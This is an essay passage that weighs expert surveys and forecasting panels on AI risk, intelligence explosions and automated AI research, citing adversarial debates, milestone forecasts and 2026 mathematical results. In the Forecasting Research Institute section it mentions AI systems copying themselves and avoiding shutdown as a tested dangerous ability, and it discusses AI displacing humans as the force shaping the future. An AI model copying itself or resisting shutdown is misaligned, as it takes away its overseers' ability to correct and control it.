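The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something much closer to a real debate, though about the risk from AI and not directly about takeoff. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in spring 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the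 project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Not all of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

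Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also didn't expect events to resolve it soon. One of the best test questions they found was whether evaluators would report dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

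Some of the disagreement was about takeoff. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The argument for an intelligence explosion is theoretical and has several steps, so a similar divide may lie behind the survey answers.

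These participants' reluctance to change their minds may not be typical of AI researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly, whereas about a quarter of the survey's respondents were already in the middle band. The project shows that long, well-informed debate can leave a disagreement about AI almost intact, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Lohn suggests that the gap between the two groups might partly reflect how people use probabilities. In principle, both groups could find the evidence for a catastrophe equally weak and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. But based on the reasons participants gave, he thinks the groups also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe.

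### Confidence in either direction

Someone who is nearly certain that the explosion argument is right, or that it is wrong, can't claim the backing of the field. Giving it a 2% chance requires believing that the 29% of respondents who put it above 60% are badly mistaken, and giving it 98% requires believing the same about the 47% who put it at 40% or lower.

An estimate of 2% needs a basis as much as an estimate of 44% does, so doubts about forecasting are no reason to treat an explosion as very unlikely. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary if nobody could estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictive policies. That may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence of how likely an explosion is.

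An outsider might still have good reasons to be confident, such as the rarity of tenfold accelerations in the past or a careful argument that the feedback loop would work. But given the survey, they should ask why so many researchers, who may well know the same reasons, have not found them decisive.

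## How good a guide to takeoff are the researchers who were surveyed?

It makes sense for outsiders to move their estimates towards the researchers' average only if the researchers know more about takeoff than they do. AI Impacts chose the researchers because they had recently published AI research. They certainly know more about building AI systems, but takeoff also depends on economics and on how research responds to extra labour. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly.

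### What a forecast of takeoff requires

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the central question, which is how two effects balance once AI does all AI research. Better software gives a company more or better AI researchers on the same computers, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists summarise the balance in a number, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

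Suppose r is 1.5. Doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the company has the equivalent of 2.8 times as many researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work but takes only 2/2.8, or 71%, of the time, and the one after that is faster still. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. That is well within the five years in the survey's explosion argument, although the survey asked about technology in general. But the estimates are uncertain, and there could be other obstacles, such as the need for computing power to test ideas. The limited evidence suggests that software alone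 could not cause an explosion if those tests had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

AI researchers are worth asking because they know experiments and training runs first-hand. But estimating r is a different skill, closer to the economics of innovation. It also requires data most academics have never seen, on how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

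### How much the respondents had thought about it

In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that people with strong prior views did not dominate the sample. That is reasonable, but the figures also weaken the case for treating the respondents as experts on the future of AI. Neither question asked how fast AI would progress after HLMI.

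The people who had thought more about AI were also more worried on average. Worry may have led them to think about AI, and a single survey can't separate that from the effect of careful thought, so it's unclear whether their views deserve more weight.

It isn't clear how large the difference is. The median estimate for human extinction was 9% among people who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little. The gap is far bigger in one table in the paper's appendix, where 71% of the first group gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of the second. But in the next table, the median for such outcomes is 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% is probably the mistake. The figure for the whole sample was 38%, so if the 71% were right, only a few percent of the remaining respondents could have given 10% or more.

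In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the sceptics spent more hours on the project than the worried specialists and remained sceptical, which is some evidence that thinking about AI risk doesn't make everyone worry. We can't tell whether prior thought is related to views on takeoff, because the paper doesn't break down answers about an intelligence explosion by how much respondents had already thought about the subject.

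### The record on milestones

Past forecasts are a more direct test. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. In the aggregate forecast, 33 of the tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. Four of the 39 show how accurate the forecasts have been so far.

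| Task | Even chance, according to the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program, from a specification and examples | Earliest of the 39 tasks | Met |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source project | By 2033, but the last of the 33 | Met |
| Routinely invent and prove theorems good enough for top journals | Between 2033 and 2047 | Partly met |
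| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | After 2047 | Met |

The 2022 survey included only the Python and theorem tasks. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the expected wait for simple Python code fell by about two and a half years between the surveys, though that could be chance. Their expected wait for theorems did not change.

Chatbots could already write a sorting program when respondents answered in October 2023, so almost any date they gave for that was too late. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues. AI systems have also improved quickly at security. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. Cybench tests attacks, not repairs, but patching a known flaw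 is mostly ordinary programming.

The forecast dates for the mathematical tasks were much later. In the survey's wording, the last task was for AI to be given a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Three results from 2026 meet or nearly meet this description.

The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. He had worked with the company's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The problem is on the Millennium list, but the proof does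 not satisfy the survey's wording. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does better on independence. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true, and holds that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with "no human input", and researchers then helped improve the presentation. It is less clear that the problem qualifies, because the hypothesis was about 25 years old and belongs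 to theoretical computer science, though P versus NP belongs to the same field and is on the Millennium list.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September fits the wording best. The company set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems, and its agents solved one in about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a smooth solution to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, at a point called a singularity. The run cost millions of dollars, but the survey's definition of "feasible" allows for that.

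How much the model relied on earlier human work is disputed. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems, asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts the two had put into its coding tool. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even if that data did help, the survey's wording rules out only *further* human input once AI has the list. So unless someone steered the agents during the run, OpenAI met this milestone more than twenty years before the survey's forecast date.

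These results also easily meet the standard of top journals. They only partly satisfy the theorem task because it requires AI to produce such work routinely and to think of the theorems itself, and people had posed all three problems.

The record looks worse than it is because forecasts that were too late can be identified sooner than forecasts that were too early. As of December 2026, a milestone that respondents expected in 2047 may have come early, but it can't yet be overdue. Later respondents did think many of the 2016 dates were too early. They gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, and for replacing truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. The 2016 forecast also put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10%. HLMI didn't arrive by then, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

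### From milestones to takeoff

Researchers who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics may still be right about takeoff. In the explosion questions, respondents assume that AI already does nearly all research, or every task, and predict what would happen next. A respondent could badly misjudge how soon AI would prove hard theorems and still be right that a shortage of computing power would prevent a tenfold speed-up.

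Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because computers can check a proof quickly and a model can learn from many attempts. Chan and colleagues think much AI research has this advantage too, but fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. Those slower fields matter for the survey's questions about technology in general.

On the other hand, researchers may have predicted the mathematics milestones too late because they underestimate how quickly improvements build on one another. If so, the probabilities they gave for a fast takeoff would be too low. We can't tell from the milestones which explanation is right.

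A forecasting contest for 2025 suggests that skill at forecasting one area doesn't reliably carry over to another. Epoch AI analysed the predictions of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected HLMI soon. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems and for one of very hard mathematics. Their median forecast for a software benchmark was slightly too high, at 88% when the best score was 81%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well overall as people who expected it later, so the year's results gave little reason to prefer either group's long-run view.

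### Researchers inside and outside the labs

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked researchers for the reasons behind their views, which the AI Impacts percentages don't include. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

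Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the 80% figure may not hold for AI researchers in general. The twenty who considered the risk severe didn't necessarily expect an explosion, because a risk can be severe without being likely. In 16 of the interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Many thought AI would find it harder to choose good research ideas than to carry them out.

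Academics doubted explosive growth more than staff at the leading AI companies did. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Company staff also discussed the subject regularly at work, and their managers encouraged it. One academic said that raising it in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

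There is some reason to trust staff at AI companies, who see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. But participants also pointed out that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies, so the staff might agree with one another even if they had learned nothing special there. The companies also have a financial reason to make big promises to investors. Academics have their own incentives, since peer review rewards criticism and an interest in intelligence explosions can damage a reputation.

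Inside knowledge probably deserves the most weight in forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, though even there insiders can be surprised. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Company staff have better data than academics for predicting what happens after full automation, but no more experience of it, because it hasn't happened yet. Researchers in industry were also less likely to answer AI Impacts' survey, so its averages probably lean towards the academic view.

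### Smaller panels of forecasters

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of acceleration in AI progress. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer uses twice the computing power and an algorithm that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

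| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Evidence that AI could do long research projects would bring the groups' forecasts of acceleration close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change theirs. The groups stayed far apart on extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events.

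This suggests a problem with the survey's explosion argument, which covers technology as a whole. A respondent might answer "unlikely" because they doubt that AI research would speed up, or because they think the rest of the world couldn't keep pace. The pilot separates these two doubts and finds much more disagreement about the second. But it had only 18 participants, and METR warns that its experts don't represent the field.

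The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two. The experts' forecast was still too low, but the scores make the improvement over earlier models look bigger than it was.

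The panel's most quotable result has a more serious problem. Its first report gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. In fact the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The blogger titotal explained why the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. The share the expert should expect is

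0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The Institute corrected the wording, so the 23% now refers to a share of panelists. It defended the original question by arguing that researchers can score a forecast of how the panel will vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the Institute should have asked the simpler one too. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the original question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures. Another critic argued that even the panel's "slow" scenario was optimistic, since it included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that this could have pushed answers towards faster progress.

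### The disagreement in late 2026

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, almost three years after the latest available AI Impacts answers. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They aren't a sample of the field, but they show that the divide between companies and universities isn't absolute, because they agree that AI could automate most AI research within a few years and that an explosion might follow.

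Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI did by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Survey respondents in 2023 had to imagine AI doing nearly all research, but researchers can now watch part of that change happen. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion. They can't settle whether diminishing returns, computing power, data or slow training runs would hold progress back once the gains are large enough, and they want governments to require AI companies to report the data that would help answer this.
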